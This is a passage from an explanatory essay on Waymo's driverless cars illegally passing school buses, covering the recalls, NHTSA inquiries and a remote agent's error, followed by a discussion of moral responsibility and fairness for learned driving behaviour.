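Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October and updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. With the new software, the cars no longer prioritised clearing the way over staying still for a school bus. The company knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault, but no collisions. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo considered its fixes sufficient and refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts.

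The violations continued, and Austin's school district had counted 24 by the middle of January 2026, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. One of them, on 12 January, had a different cause, a remote agent's wrong answer. According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children. The car sent a remote agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

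The car had stopped correctly, and the fallback then led it to commit a violation, though it did no worse than the five human drivers who passed the same bus. Because driving past a loading bus can kill a child and waiting usually takes only a minute or so, a single "No" does not seem enough to release a car that has already stopped.

Waymo also worked with the school district to collect data on buses' light patterns in various conditions. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* reports that the company said it had seen "material improvement" since its software update. But NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles on 6 November 2026, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026)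 reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. NHTSA will examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées*). That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it. Nobody outside Waymo can calculate how often its cars fail without knowing how many stopped buses they met, a figure NHTSA requested in December 2025.

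The two recalls of November 2026 covered a larger fleet of 4,488 vehicles, with both the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's system, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The recall over closed freeway lanes lists eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Waymo has paused freeway rides as an interim remedy. As with the floods, the quickest response to unreliable learned behaviour was to shrink the operational design domain.

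### Whether anyone chose what the car did

Some people object to learned behaviour on moral grounds even when it is safe on average. If a network steers towards one person and away from another in a situation nobody foresaw, nobody decided who should bear the risk, and nobody may be able to explain afterwards why it fell on that person. The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a related problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). It seems unfair to blame manufacturers for a learning machine's behaviour if they could neither predict nor control it, but then there may be no one to blame.

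The usual reply is that designers chose the training data, the objective and the limits, and chose to put the car on the road knowing that it would meet scenes they had not considered. They could predict that it would make mistakes, though not which ones. A company that releases thousands of cars knowing this can fairly be held responsible for the results, much as the owner of a badly trained dog is responsible for a bite that nobody could have predicted in detail.

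The school bus case supports this reply. No one at Waymo chose to have cars pass stopped buses, but people chose both of the conflicting aims and released the new prediction method without finding the conflict. They could also correct the problem by changing which aim took priority.

Choosing the data is harder when the right answer is in dispute. LaCroix points out that rare events are difficult to learn even when there is a correct response, and that a moral dilemma may have no agreed answer to train on. The Moral Machine, an online experiment, collected nearly 40 million responses to imaginary crashes, and three of its researchers later suggested using such opinions to automate decisions. Designers who did this would be choosing to follow a survey. LaCroix objects that a network trained and tested on these opinions would show only how closely it matched the average opinion.

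Tracing a decision is different from choosing it, and a trace can identify the component responsible without explaining why it behaved as it did. NHTSA asked Waymo to explain briefly the decision-making behind each possible violation, and to add displays of what the software perceived and planned if the video did not make it clear. In its recall filing, Waymo named the release, the changed component and the feature that set the cars moving. This was enough to assign responsibility and write a correction, but it did not explain why the prediction method treated some stopped cars as obstructions and not others. An engineer would need to know that to predict where else the method might fail.

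Even this partial account was possible because Waymo's software has separate parts whose outputs engineers can examine. If a single network had turned camera images into steering, they might have been able to say only that the new version passed school buses and the old one did not. The objection about tracing is therefore stronger against pure end-to-end systems than against Waymo's design.

The objection about tracing also applies, at least partly, to human drivers, since someone who swerves in half a second may be unable to explain why afterwards.

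The reply about data and limits works better for responsibility than for fairness. A company can be responsible for an injury without having decided that the injured person should bear more risk than others. Engineers can look for differences in treatment that nobody chose by replaying a scene in simulation with one detail changed, such as replacing a walking pedestrian with a wheelchair user who follows the same path at the same speed. If the car passes the wheelchair user 30 centimetres closer, they have found such a difference without having to interpret the network's parameters. If the company then leaves the difference in the software, it has chosen to keep it.
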